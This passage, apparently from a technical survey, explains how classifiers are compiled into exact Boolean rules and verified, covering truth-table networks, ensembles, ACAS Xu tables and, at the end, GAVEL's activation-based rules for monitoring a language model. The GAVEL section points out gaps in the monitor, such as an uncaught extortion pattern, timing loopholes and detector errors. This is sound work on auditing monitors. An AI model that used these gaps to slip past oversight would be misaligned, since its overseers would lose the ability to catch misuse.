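Larger real datasets are harder. The Adult dataset covers more than 48,000 people and has 130 yes/no features. After 15 minutes the solver was at 76.1% accuracy, no better than always predicting the lower income bracket, and after two hours it reached 80.3%. Starting from RIPPER's rules raised the two-hour result to 85.2%, and removing 70% of the literals those rules didn't use raised it to 85.5%. Pammer and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation. When time runs out, the solver returns the best DNF found so far, which may not be optimal.

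### Units with few inputs

In a truth-table network, each unit takes at most nine bits and outputs one bit. Each unit contains a small neural network with ordinary weights, so it can compute functions that a single neuron can't. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues turn such networks into rules in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (2023). After training, a program runs each unit on all $2^9 = 512$ patterns and finds a smallest DNF with Quine-McCluskey. No function of nine inputs needs more than 256 terms, so each DNF has at most $9 \times 256 = 2{,}304$ literals. The rules they found were much shorter. On Adult, the average size was about 80 in a large model and 5 in a small one.

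Two further steps shorten the rules. Some bit patterns can't occur, such as "born in the UK and born in the US", so the program assigns them whichever output gives the shorter DNF. This doesn't change predictions on real inputs. The program also merges units with nearly identical truth tables, which can change predictions. Together, the steps reduced the small Adult model's total rule size from 909 to 673 and its accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%. The table gives accuracies, with total rule sizes in brackets.

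| Model | COMPAS (re-arrest) | Adult (income) | HELOC (credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table rules, large | 68.7% (4,893) | 85.1% (22,896) | 73.3% (103,763) |
| Truth-table rules, small | 66.4% (155) | 84.2% (673) | 72.7% (574) |
| Decision tree | 67.3% (12,090) | 83.7% (316,410) | 70.9% (9,522) |
| Weighted sum of short rules | 68.5% (20) | 85.2% (23) | 73.2% (104) |

Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sum of short rules clearly performs best here. But they point out that it doesn't support more than two classes and that it failed on genetic data with over 20,000 features. Their own method handled that data, using 1,064 rules in one case and 9,472 in another.

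Short rules make some problems visible. One model for the Adult dataset reaches 83.6% accuracy with only a few rules, each of which can add or subtract a point. One rule subtracts a point from people born in certain Latin American countries, which an accuracy score would not have revealed.

Stacking units in layers can bring back the exponential growth. If each unit takes nine inputs, a second-layer unit can depend on 81 of the network's inputs and a third-layer unit on 729. Ten tables with 5,120 rows in total describe a two-layer classifier of 81 inputs. But if every unit computes parity, the network computes the parity of all 81 inputs, and its smallest DNF has $2^{80}$ terms, about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. Parity is still easy to compile into an OBDD, but some other functions aren't. Because layers of small units can reproduce any circuit, checking a layered network is as hard in the worst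 case as solving SAT.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, combine small tables with XOR. Their program finds the inputs that most influence the current circuit's errors, builds a truth table over those inputs only, looks for a short DNF for this table, and XORs it into the circuit. A second program converts the finished circuit into an exactly equivalent neural network. On artificial functions that depend on few inputs, the resulting networks beat conventionally trained ones in several settings with little data and lost in others. Each correction is short, but the whole function may have no short DNF. Parity, for example, has none, even though it is an XOR of single literals.

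### Votes of small models

Even a classifier with a single layer of truth-table units combines their outputs by a vote. If 21 rules each depend on one input and have equal weight, the classifier is a majority vote, with the very long DNF described in the second section. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to answer questions about such combinations, including whether some of an input's values are enough to determine the classifier's answer.

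| Classifier | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Fixed number of trees | Polynomial time |
| Any number of very small trees | coNP-complete |
| One neuron | Polynomial time |
| Two neurons | coNP-complete |

Making the trees smaller doesn't help in the worst case. A random forest can represent a CNF with one tree per clause, as the previous section explained, and a clause with three literals needs only a four-leaf tree.

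Using fewer trees does make the classifier easier to check. We can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree, check whether an input can reach all of those leaves, and count the votes. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while 100 trees with four leaves each give $4^{100}$, about $10^{60}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. If the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, as they assume, the exponent will grow with the number of trees whatever method is used.

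The difficulty with two neurons comes from adding up weights. Suppose one neuron fires if a weighted sum is at least $t$, and the other fires if the same sum is at most $t$. Both fire only if some of the weights add up to exactly $t$, and deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-complete. But the problem is hard only when the weights are very large. If they are small whole numbers, a decision diagram can track both sums at once. With sums between 0 and 100, the diagram needs at most 10,201 nodes per input, so the NP-completeness result is no reason to avoid neurons with such small weights.

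### Extracting a program and proving that it is right

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, train small networks on family trees and graphs, then attempt a two-part proof of what the networks compute. One network must decide whether a person has a father, and another whether one point in a graph can be reached from another within six steps. The rules have to work for any number of people or points, so no truth table can cover every case.

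1. *The formula matches the network.* A program divides all possible inputs into cases and computes an interval that must contain the network's output in each. In one network, the output is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A positive output means yes, so the network computes "there is a $y$ who is the father of $x$".
2. *The formula matches the intended rule.* For suitable formulas, if there is any counterexample, there is also a small one, so checking finitely many small cases is enough.

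Both parts succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on ten main tasks and 22 of 40 on four auxiliary ones. The success rate ranged from 10 of 10 for "has a father" to 1 of 10 for "is a sister of". In 18 of the 44 failures, the program found a counterexample to the final network. In the other 26, the first part succeeded but the second couldn't handle the formula, usually because it contained a negated relation.

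In 108 attempts, the network made no errors on validation or test data. The proof failed for 12 of these networks, and at least two of the 12 were wrong. Those two were supposed to find points with a certain number of outgoing edges, but they also required at least one point in the graph not to be red. This made no difference on the test graphs, but the two networks fail when every point is red.

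The method works on tasks where someone can already write the right answer as a formula using only "there exists", AND and OR on relations, or small counts. Most classifiers learn from data because nobody has a formula for the right answer. The first part of the proof doesn't require one, but its result can be hard to read. For "is next to a red point", the program first produced a formula of 355,428 characters, which it then simplified to a short rule. The networks had at most 12 hidden nodes, though later networks could reuse earlier ones as building blocks. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds.

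A checker that tests only some properties of the intended rule can accept networks that have learned the wrong rule. In a second experiment, Hara and Watanabe checked networks on two simple tasks only for monotonicity and, in one task, symmetry. After they added the checker's counterexamples to training, all 20 networks passed, but 12 of them were wrong. A rule that always gives the same answer would also have passed.

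### Does ordinary training favour simple functions?

These methods would matter less if ordinary training already produced functions with short formulas. There is good evidence that neural networks favour simple functions in some sense. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment with random weights in networks with seven yes/no inputs. Almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions of seven such inputs have truth tables without any pattern, but the functions that came up most often all had truth tables that compress well. When the researchers trained the networks, the error on unseen inputs was higher for target functions that compress less well.

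*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a related result for a single neuron that fires when its weighted sum is above 0. With random weights, every possible number of 1s in its truth table is equally likely. A neuron with seven inputs therefore has a 1/128 chance of outputting 0 for every input combination, whereas a random truth table has a $1/2^{128}$ chance of being all 0s. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews more evidence of this kind.

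However, a compressible truth table doesn't imply a short DNF. No function needs a longer DNF than parity, yet a one-line program can generate parity's truth table. Training seems to avoid parity, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work explaining that parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of its inputs gives no information about the output. But majority also needs a very long DNF, and a single neuron can learn it easily.

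For transformers, the networks behind most language models, researchers often measure simplicity by sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output for a given input. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that with random weights and long enough inputs, a transformer almost surely computes a function with sensitivity 0 on at least one input. This rules out parity and FIRST, the function that outputs the first bit, because flipping the first bit always changes the output of both. FIRST's DNF is a single literal, yet the paper predicts that transformers effectively can't learn it, so a preference for low sensitivity can work against a short formula.

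*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) criticises average sensitivity as a measure, partly because it doesn't show that the first and last words or word pieces influence language models most. The paper also cites a theorem that Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998. If a function has average sensitivity $I$, some function of at most $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$ variables agrees with it on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. With $I = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the exponent is 200 times a constant, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a classifier with a few hundred inputs, and even a much better bound would allow the two functions to disagree on some inputs.

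A simple function can also be the wrong one. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on 3,200 random functions with some of the input bits corrupted. The best predictor for corrupted inputs is often less sensitive than the true function. The transformers tended to be worse at learning the true function when the gap in sensitivity was larger.

Training may also favor one logical form over another. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks with 16 hidden neurons on CNFs with eight two-literal clauses and 16 distinct variables. Training seemed to favor DNFs, at least in the example shown. The smallest DNF for such a function has $2^8 = 256$ terms, but the smallest DNF for its negation has only eight, so the networks may have learned the negation.

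These results suggest that trained classifiers are usually far from the worst case, which may be why some of them compile. They don't guarantee this for a particular classifier, and they can't rule out rare exceptions. For example, the 60-input classifier in the first section has almost the same average sensitivity with or without the flaw that has a 40-bit trigger.

### Short enough to read, small enough to check

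Researchers disagree about whether logic gate networks are easier to understand than ordinary neural networks. Those who think they are point to small examples, such as a network that learned to produce a checkerboard pattern with six gates, one of them redundant. A person can follow every step of that network, whereas explanations of ordinary networks are usually approximate and could miss some of the network's behaviour.

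The sceptics reply that useful gate networks can have millions of gates, and that people need higher-level concepts to understand anything that large, whether it is made of gates or neurons. The optimists accept that someone still has to work out what the parts represent. But they argue that people must also trace how the parts affect each other, which is much easier when each gate has only two inputs.

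The sceptics' argument about size is convincing when the reader is a person. At ten seconds per gate, a person would need 75 minutes to look once at every gate in a 450-gate network, like some of those that Kresse and colleagues verified. A million gates would take 116 days without a break. Because the wiring is random, the reader also can't use it to tell which gates belong together. For a checking program, however, 450 gates is very small, and exact two-input gates are an advantage because each one translates directly into a few clauses.

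A classifier can also be short enough to read but hard to check. For example, two neurons, each with 100 large weights, fit on one page, but it may be infeasible to decide whether any input makes both fire.

A proof only requires the logic to be small enough for a machine to check. Reading the logic is more useful for deciding what to prove. For example, someone who sees a rule that subtracts a point for a person's birthplace knows to ask whether birthplace can change the answer, and a checker can then settle this for every input.

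## Is a short rule that is almost right good enough for a safety check?

A formula that may be wrong on a few inputs can be much shorter than an exact one, so if a classifier's exact formula is too long to write down, someone might check a short approximation instead. Under the usual definition, which Blais and Tan (2013) use in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, one function ε-approximates another if they disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

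A small error rate ε doesn't guarantee that the formula matches the classifier on any particular input. Suppose a classifier has 40 input bits and the formula disagrees with it on one input in a million, or about 1.1 million of the 1.1 trillion possible inputs. We then use the formula to prove that the output is always 0 when a condition P holds. If P fixes 20 of the 40 bits, 1,048,576 inputs satisfy it. This is fewer than the number of disagreements, so the classifier could output 1 on every input that satisfies P.

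A short rule that is almost right may well be wrong on the cases that matter. A program that shortens a DNF loses the least accuracy by dropping the terms that cover the fewest inputs, and those terms describe rare exceptions. For the flawed 60-input classifier from the first section, it would drop the term that describes the flaw, so the flaw would be missing from the short rule but still present in the classifier.

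### When an approximation can still prove something

An approximation can support a proof if it errs in only one direction. Our three-input neuron computes (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C). If we drop the last term, the formula is wrong only on 010, where it gives 0 but the neuron fires. The neuron therefore fires whenever the shorter formula gives 1, which includes every input where A and B are both 1. We can't rely on the formula's 0s in the same way, because it gives 0 whenever A is 0, including on 010.

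The formula A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) errs in the other direction. It is wrong only on 101, where it gives 1 but the neuron does not fire, so its 0s are always correct. It gives 0 whenever A is 0 and C is 1, so the neuron never fires on those inputs. Together, the two formulas determine the neuron's output on every input except 010 and 101.

Rossman (2016), in *PARITY ∉ AC0 from DNF Sparsification*, uses a theorem by Gopalan, Meka and Reingold. For any DNF with at most $k$ literals per term, the theorem provides two formulas, one that bounds the function from below and one that bounds it from above. The number of terms they need depends on $k$ and the permitted error, but not on the number of inputs.

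If a classifier isn't already a DNF, one must prove that the error is one-sided. For a lower bound, this means showing that each term is an implicant of the classifier, which takes one SAT query per term. The effort is worthwhile if the same bound then helps to prove many properties.

The other remedy is to use a SAT solver to prove that the formula and the classifier agree on every input that satisfies condition P. Anything we prove about the formula under that condition then also holds for the classifier. But this proof requires encoding the whole classifier, so for a single property it is usually simpler to check the classifier directly.

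### How much shorter a DNF becomes

An exact DNF for a majority vote of 101 inputs needs about $2 \times 10^{29}$ terms. In *Approximation by DNF*, O’Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved that $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ terms are enough for a majority vote of $n$ inputs at any fixed error rate above zero. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) shows that this is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

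Choosing the terms at random shows why so few are enough. Suppose the DNF has $2^{40}$ terms, about 1.1 trillion, and each is an AND of 40 inputs drawn at random with repeats allowed. If a share $p$ of the inputs are 1, each term is true with probability $p^{40}$, so on average $(2p)^{40}$ terms are true. This average changes very quickly around $p = 1/2$. The DNF is wrong if no term is true when the majority is 1, or if some term is true when the majority is 0.

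| Inputs equal to 1 | Average number of true terms | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 45 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 51 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 55 | 30 | less than one in a trillion |

The approximate DNF has an expected error rate of about 9% over all inputs. It is more than $10^{17}$ times shorter than the exact DNF but still far too long to read. Nearly all of its errors are on close votes, where changing a few input bits changes the answer. Safety checks are often about these inputs.

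Allowing some errors also shortens the formula for parity. To approximate the parity of 20 inputs, Blais and Tan's construction splits them into two halves and outputs 1 if at least one half contains an even number of 1s. If the total number of 1s is odd, exactly one half has an even number, so the output is correct. If the total is even, the output is correctly 0 when both halves are odd, but wrongly 1 when both are even. The formula is therefore wrong on a quarter of all inputs, and every error is a 1 that should be a 0. It has 1,024 terms, compared with 524,288 for exact parity.

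In general, the construction needs $2^{(1-2\varepsilon)n}$ terms, so the saving disappears as the error rate ε approaches zero. An error rate of a quarter saves many terms but is too high for a safety check. At an error rate of one in a million, a lower bound proved by Blais and Tan implies that a DNF for parity on 40 inputs still needs over 99.98% of the 550 billion terms in the exact version.

Parity is still unusually easy to approximate. For a fixed error rate, almost every function needs at least on the order of $2^n/n$ terms, and on the order of $2^n/\log n$ terms are enough for any function. Allowing errors therefore does little to shorten the rules for functions without structure.

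### Weak and strong approximation

Compiled forms raise the same question. In *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, de Colnet and Mengel (2020) distinguish two kinds of approximation. If $g$ approximates $f$ and inputs are equally likely, the conditions are:

$$\text{weak:}\quad \Pr[f \ne g] \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{strong:}\quad \Pr[f \ne g] \le \varepsilon \cdot \Pr[f = 1]$$

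Suppose a monitor with 40 input bits raises an alarm on one input in a million, or about 1.1 million inputs in total. A formula that never raises an alarm is a weak approximation of this monitor with ε equal to one in a million, but it is useless as a monitor. The strong definition excludes it for any ε below 1. With ε = 1%, a strong approximation can make at most about 11,000 errors, counting both missed and false alarms.

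Strong approximation makes approximate counting possible, because $f$ and $g$ have nearly the same number of 1s. It can even prove that a property holds, if $f$ marks the property's violations. Suppose ε is below 1 and $g$ is always 0. Every violation is then an error, but the errors can be at most a share ε of the violations, so there are no violations. This proof requires a strong approximation of the violations, which a strong approximation of the classifier doesn't provide. Finding a strong approximation of the violations can't be easy in general, because it would tell us whether a CNF has a solution.

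Permitting errors doesn't always make compilation feasible. De Colnet and Mengel prove that for any ε below 1/2, some functions need an exponentially large d-DNNF even for a weak approximation. Other functions are almost always 0, so the constant 0 is a good weak approximation, but every strong approximation needs an exponentially large d-DNNF. The second kind comes from systems of parity equations, with one equation for every 100 variables. With $m$ equations, the d-DNNF has size at least $(1-\varepsilon)2^m/4$. At ε = 1/2, this lower bound is about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ for 10,000 variables but only 128 for 1,000 variables.

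Single neurons are easier to approximate. De Colnet and Mengel cite a 2011 result by Gopalan and colleagues that gives every threshold function a strong approximation by an OBDD whose size is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, although some threshold functions need exponentially large OBDDs to represent them exactly. Replacing each neuron in a network with such an approximation is still risky, because a neuron in a later layer receives only the patterns that earlier layers can produce. These may be a tiny share of all patterns, and the errors could be concentrated among them.

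### A collision-avoidance rule written out exactly

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses among five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. Its designers computed the rule by optimisation, without training a model on examples. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. They then calculated the expected penalty for each advisory in each state and stored the penalties in tables. In flight, the system looks up the nearest stored state and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty.

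In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) converted all five tables, one for each previous advisory, into exact OBDDs. Six quantities describe a state.

| Quantity | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Time until vertical separation is lost | 10 | 4 |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 41 | 6 |
| Direction of the other aircraft | 39 | 6 |
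| Relative heading of the other aircraft | 39 | 6 |
| Own speed | 12 | 4 |
| Other aircraft's speed | 12 | 4 |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 89,799,840 states per table. The code has 30 bits, so there are about 1.07 billion patterns, and only 8.4% of them represent a state.

The construction starts from a DNF for each advisory, with one 30-literal term for every state that receives it. The program adds the terms in batches and merges identical parts as it goes. The result is compact because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. To help the merging, Boniol and colleagues number the values with a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in a Gray code (010 to 110).

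The variable order affected the size of the diagrams here too. For the table used after a strong right turn, automatic reordering reduced the node count from 902,180 to 483,638. Because every state has exactly one advisory, the program stores diagrams for four advisories and assigns the fifth to all remaining states. Boniol and colleagues then turned the diagrams into C code and compared the code's output with every table entry.

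The compiled code takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the costs. A table that stored only the best advisory, at three bits per state, would take about 34 MB, roughly 12 to 19 times as much as the diagrams. On four small computer boards, the diagrams took an average of 3 to 7 microseconds per evaluation, compared with 72 to 514 for the neural networks described next.

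### Networks that imitate the tables

Before these diagrams existed, engineers had tried to replace the tables with neural networks. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to predict the costs in an earlier version of the tables, with heavier penalties for errors that could change the best advisory. The network chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of states, and matched 90% to 94% of the turn advisories. It was 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost.

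Boniol and colleagues compared five of the small networks with the exact tables, one for each previous advisory.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

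An overall average can hide this difference. If 95% of states were clear of conflict, the first network would match its table on 95.7% of all states, even though it gives a different advisory in over 40% of the states that need a turn.

But the comparison probably makes the networks look worse than they were. The tables that Julian and colleagues used had 120 million states in total, while the five tables in the new study have 449 million and include a tenth value for the time until vertical separation is lost. Some of the disagreement may come from changes to the tables rather than from poor imitation.

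An advisory that differs from the table's is also not always worse. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors and found that the final networks were, on average, as safe as the table they imitated. Near mid-air collisions occurred in 1.45 of every 10,000 encounters with the networks, compared with 1.47 with the table.

Such averages don't rule out collisions in particular situations. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for them by working backwards. They took all states in which the aircraft are dangerously close, divided them into small cells, and computed which states could have led there one second earlier. They rounded each earlier state and ran the network on it to see whether it would have given the advisory needed to get there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft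 were far enough apart to be outside the system's range.

They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They still found collisions, and with smaller cells they found some that also occur with the original, unrounded networks. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

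### Ten published properties, checked on the exact tables

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and tested ten properties on the 45 small networks. Some properties applied to nearly all of the networks and others to only one. Boniol and colleagues checked the same properties on the exact diagrams. For each property, they built one diagram for the situations it covers and another for the advisories it permits, then combined both with the table's diagram to look for a covered situation with a forbidden advisory, as in the earlier example with our neuron's OBDD.

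The last column lists the tables that violate each property, named by previous advisory.

| | Property | Result on networks in 2017 | Tables that violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: cost of "clear" stays below a limit | Held for 41, unfinished for 4 | Clear, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst choice | Held for 1, failed for 35 | Clear, strong left, strong right |
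| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Held for 42 | None |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: not "clear" | Held for 42 | None |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Held for 1 | Weak right, strong right |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Held for 1 | None |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | Weak left, weak right |
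| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | Failed for 1 | None |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | Held for 1 | None |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | Held for 1 | None |

Property 8 applies to only one table, so there were 46 checks, of which 10 failed. Boniol and colleagues looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and confirmed that they are real violations.

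They conclude that several properties verified on networks are false for the tables. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the 2017 tests had already refuted property 2 on most networks and never settled property 7, so only properties 1 and 5 could show such a discrepancy. The proof of property 5 covered only the network for aircraft at the same altitude with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, and the corresponding table also satisfies the property. The two tables that violate it are for previous advisories on which the 2017 study hadn't tested it.

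Properties 1 and 2 are about costs, which the diagrams don't store, so the new study must have checked replacements stated in terms of advisories. The two properties fail on exactly the same tables, which suggests that they had the same replacement, perhaps that the advisory must be "clear of conflict". That requirement would differ from property 1 and be stricter than property 2. None of the ten failures clearly shows that the same statement is true of a network and false of its table.

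A proof about a network does not necessarily cover the table it imitates, or the reverse. Property 8, for example, holds for the exact table but failed on the network. The 2017 paper traced the failure to a state where the network differed from the version of the table used at the time, and reported a plan to retrain the network.

### Is the rule wrong, or the property?

A failed check shows that a rule and a property disagree, but somebody still has to decide which is wrong. When property 2 failed on 35 networks, *Reluplex* judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, which the property had not allowed for. Similarly, the violations of property 5 could be dangerous advisories, or the property could be too strict for an aircraft that is already turning right. Engineers could find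 out by simulating those encounters.

Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the ground truth. Neither seems suitable, since the aim is to keep aircraft apart. The tables are optimal only for the designers' model of how aircraft move and the penalties they chose. The table that Julian and colleagues started from was also an approximation, because its designers had made it 180 times smaller than the original by removing states where its values changed smoothly. In simulation, this table didn't prevent every near-collision, and an exact diagram of it would give the same advisories in those encounters.

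A property that passes can also be faulty. If its range contains none of the table's stored values, it holds without testing anything. The 2017 properties often cover very narrow ranges, which suit a network with continuous inputs but may miss every value in a table. Property 10, for example, limits the relative heading to a range of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. If the table's 39 headings are evenly spaced, they are over nine degrees apart, so at most one can be in that range. Confirming that each property covers at least one state, as Kresse and colleagues did for their fairness results, would catch this problem.

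### What the exact diagrams leave out

The diagrams describe a grid of stored states. The system rounds each real state to the nearest stored one, so the diagrams determine its advisory everywhere. But a check that covers only the stored states within a property's range can miss entries that the system uses for real states in that range. For example, Property 5 covers distances from 250 to 400 feet. If 300 and 450 feet are neighbouring values in the table, the system uses the entry for 450 feet when a real intruder is at 390 feet, and the check leaves that entry out. To cover real flights, the check has to include every stored state to which the system could round a state in the range.

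The missing costs are a bigger limitation. With several intruders, the system combines each intruder's costs before choosing an advisory, so knowing the best advisory for each one separately isn't enough. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that storing the lowest costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

Costs can matter even with one intruder. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu allows for sensor errors by averaging costs over several possible states. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a state where "clear of conflict" costs 1 and a left turn costs 2, and a 40% chance of one where the costs are 100 and 2. The average costs are 40.6 and 2, so the system turns left, although "clear of conflict" is best in the more likely state. The version they studied also adjusted the costs during flight, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early.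 A proof about the best advisory in each table entry doesn't cover the averaging or these adjustments.

It also doesn't cover what happens over time, because all ten properties concern a single decision, while a collision results from a series of decisions and the movements between them. Bak and Tran's backward search handles such series and might also work on the exact diagrams, which are quick to evaluate and already use rounded inputs, but it would have to include the steps that use costs.

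The tables are small enough to check without diagrams, although Boniol and colleagues call this computationally prohibitive. Their own comparison of the C code with every table entry was a task of about the same size. They measured an average of 123 microseconds per random table lookup on a desktop computer, so checking all 90 million states would take about three hours, and a single pass can check all ten properties. Reading the entries in order should be much faster. The diagram's code takes 0.45 microseconds per evaluation, or about 40 seconds for a full pass. The diagrams are most useful for running the rule on small aircraft computers and for answering new questions without another pass through the table.

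## How much of a language model's behaviour can be put in this form?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible inputs of 20 tokens (about 15 English words). Encoding one such input takes 340 yes/no variables. Prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

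Verifying transformers is undecidable when the input can be any length, as Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*. This means that no program can answer every verification question correctly, even with unlimited computing time. A length limit makes the number of inputs finite, but $10^{100}$ inputs are still far too many to try. The solvers and compilers in earlier sections handled networks with at most thousands of neurons, while language models have billions of weights. An exhaustive proof therefore has to be about something smaller, such as a set of rules that monitors the model, a part of the model, or a simpler program that stands in for it.

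### Rules over a model's activations

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) monitors a language model with written Boolean rules. As the model writes, detectors use its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, to identify which of 23 concepts are present, such as "threaten", "payment tools" and "masquerade as human". The rules combine these detections to determine when to stop the model, replace its answer or steer it. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where defenders share detection rules as text.

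The published rule for phishing is

$$c_8 \land (c_2 \lor c_6 \lor c_{20})$$

Here $c_8$ means that the model is creating content, $c_2$ that it tells someone to click or enter something, $c_6$ that it tells someone to provide something, and $c_{20}$ that personal information is present. None of the nine published rules contains a negation. For rules like this, we can find all the prime implicants by multiplying out the brackets and dropping any term that contains another. The phishing rule has three:

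$$(c_8 \land c_2) \lor (c_8 \land c_6) \lor (c_8 \land c_{20})$$

The table does the same for all nine. A "directive" is any of seven instructions to the user, such as to buy, click or send something.

| Rule | Concepts that trigger it | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content, with clicking, providing or personal information | 3 |
| SQL injection (database attack) | Writing a database query, with incorrect syntax | 1 |
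| Delusion | Conspiracy, with emotional engagement, a human persona or sycophancy | 3 |
| Anti-LGBTQ | Creating content, LGBTQ+ topic, with a threat or hate speech | 2 |
| Elections | Creating content, with electoral politics | 1 |
| Racism | Creating content, ethnic or racial topic, with a threat or hate speech | 2 |
| Tax scam | A threat, with taxation | 1 |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement, with a directive or payment tools, and trust-building or a human persona | 16 |
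| E-commerce scam | Personal information and payment tools, with a directive | 7 |

Together the rules have 36 terms of two or three literals each. The 23 reports have $2^{23} = 8{,}388{,}608$ combinations, so a laptop can also check any property of the rules in a fraction of a second by trying every combination.

No term in the list contains another, so none is redundant. If we delete a term, the combination in which only that term's concepts are present no longer triggers an alarm.

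All nine rules fire when all 23 concepts are present, so any two rules with different actions will conflict on at least that combination. Whoever deploys the rules has to rank them by priority or give them all the same action.

To look for gaps, we need a property that specifies when an alarm should sound. Suppose we want an alarm whenever the model threatens someone, tells them to send something and mentions a means of payment. This combination describes simple extortion, but it triggers no alarm because no term consists only of these three concepts. Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't set out to cover every kind of misuse, and one more rule would close this gap.

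An exhaustive comparison can also catch clerical errors. The paper gives the phishing rule a second time in a more readable syntax, with "grant" ($c_5$) where the formula has "provide" ($c_6$). When the model is creating content and telling someone to provide something, with no other concept present, the formula raises an alarm but the readable version doesn't.

Reading the terms shows where the rules may be too broad. Creating content that contains personal information is enough to trigger the phishing rule, so writing a CV would trigger it. A neutral article about how officials count votes fits the elections rule.

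The rules also ignore timing. A concept counts as present if the detectors have reported it anywhere in a window of tokens, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation. Because the rules have no negations, later text can never cancel an alarm. The concepts in a rule don't have to occur together, so a cover letter at the start of a conversation and a question about an election at the end can trigger the elections rule.

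### Errors in the detectors

All of these checks take the detectors' outputs as given. They prove, for example, that an alarm sounds whenever the detectors flag both a threat and taxation, but not that one sounds whenever the model runs a tax scam, because the detectors may miss the threat.

To build the detectors, Rozenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate 300 short examples of each concept. They told the monitored model to think about the concept while revising each example, and recorded the outputs of its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They then trained a small neural network to turn these recordings, tens of thousands of numbers per token, into a probability for each concept. A threshold turns each probability into a 0 or a 1.

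A verifier might be able to prove that small changes to the activations leave a particular report from the detector unchanged. But nobody has formally defined which activations amount to "making a threat", so the detector's accuracy can't be proved and has to be measured with tests.

In tests on the model Mistral-7B, the rules caught an average of 94% of misuse conversations, ranging from 86% for tax scams to 100% for romance scams and anti-LGBTQ content. GPT-4.1 wrote these conversations, along with 500 harmless ones on similar topics for each category. False alarms on the harmless ones were rare in the main results, but the paper's figures vary. For e-commerce, the false alarm rate is 0% in one table, 4% in another and 14% in a comparison of detector designs.

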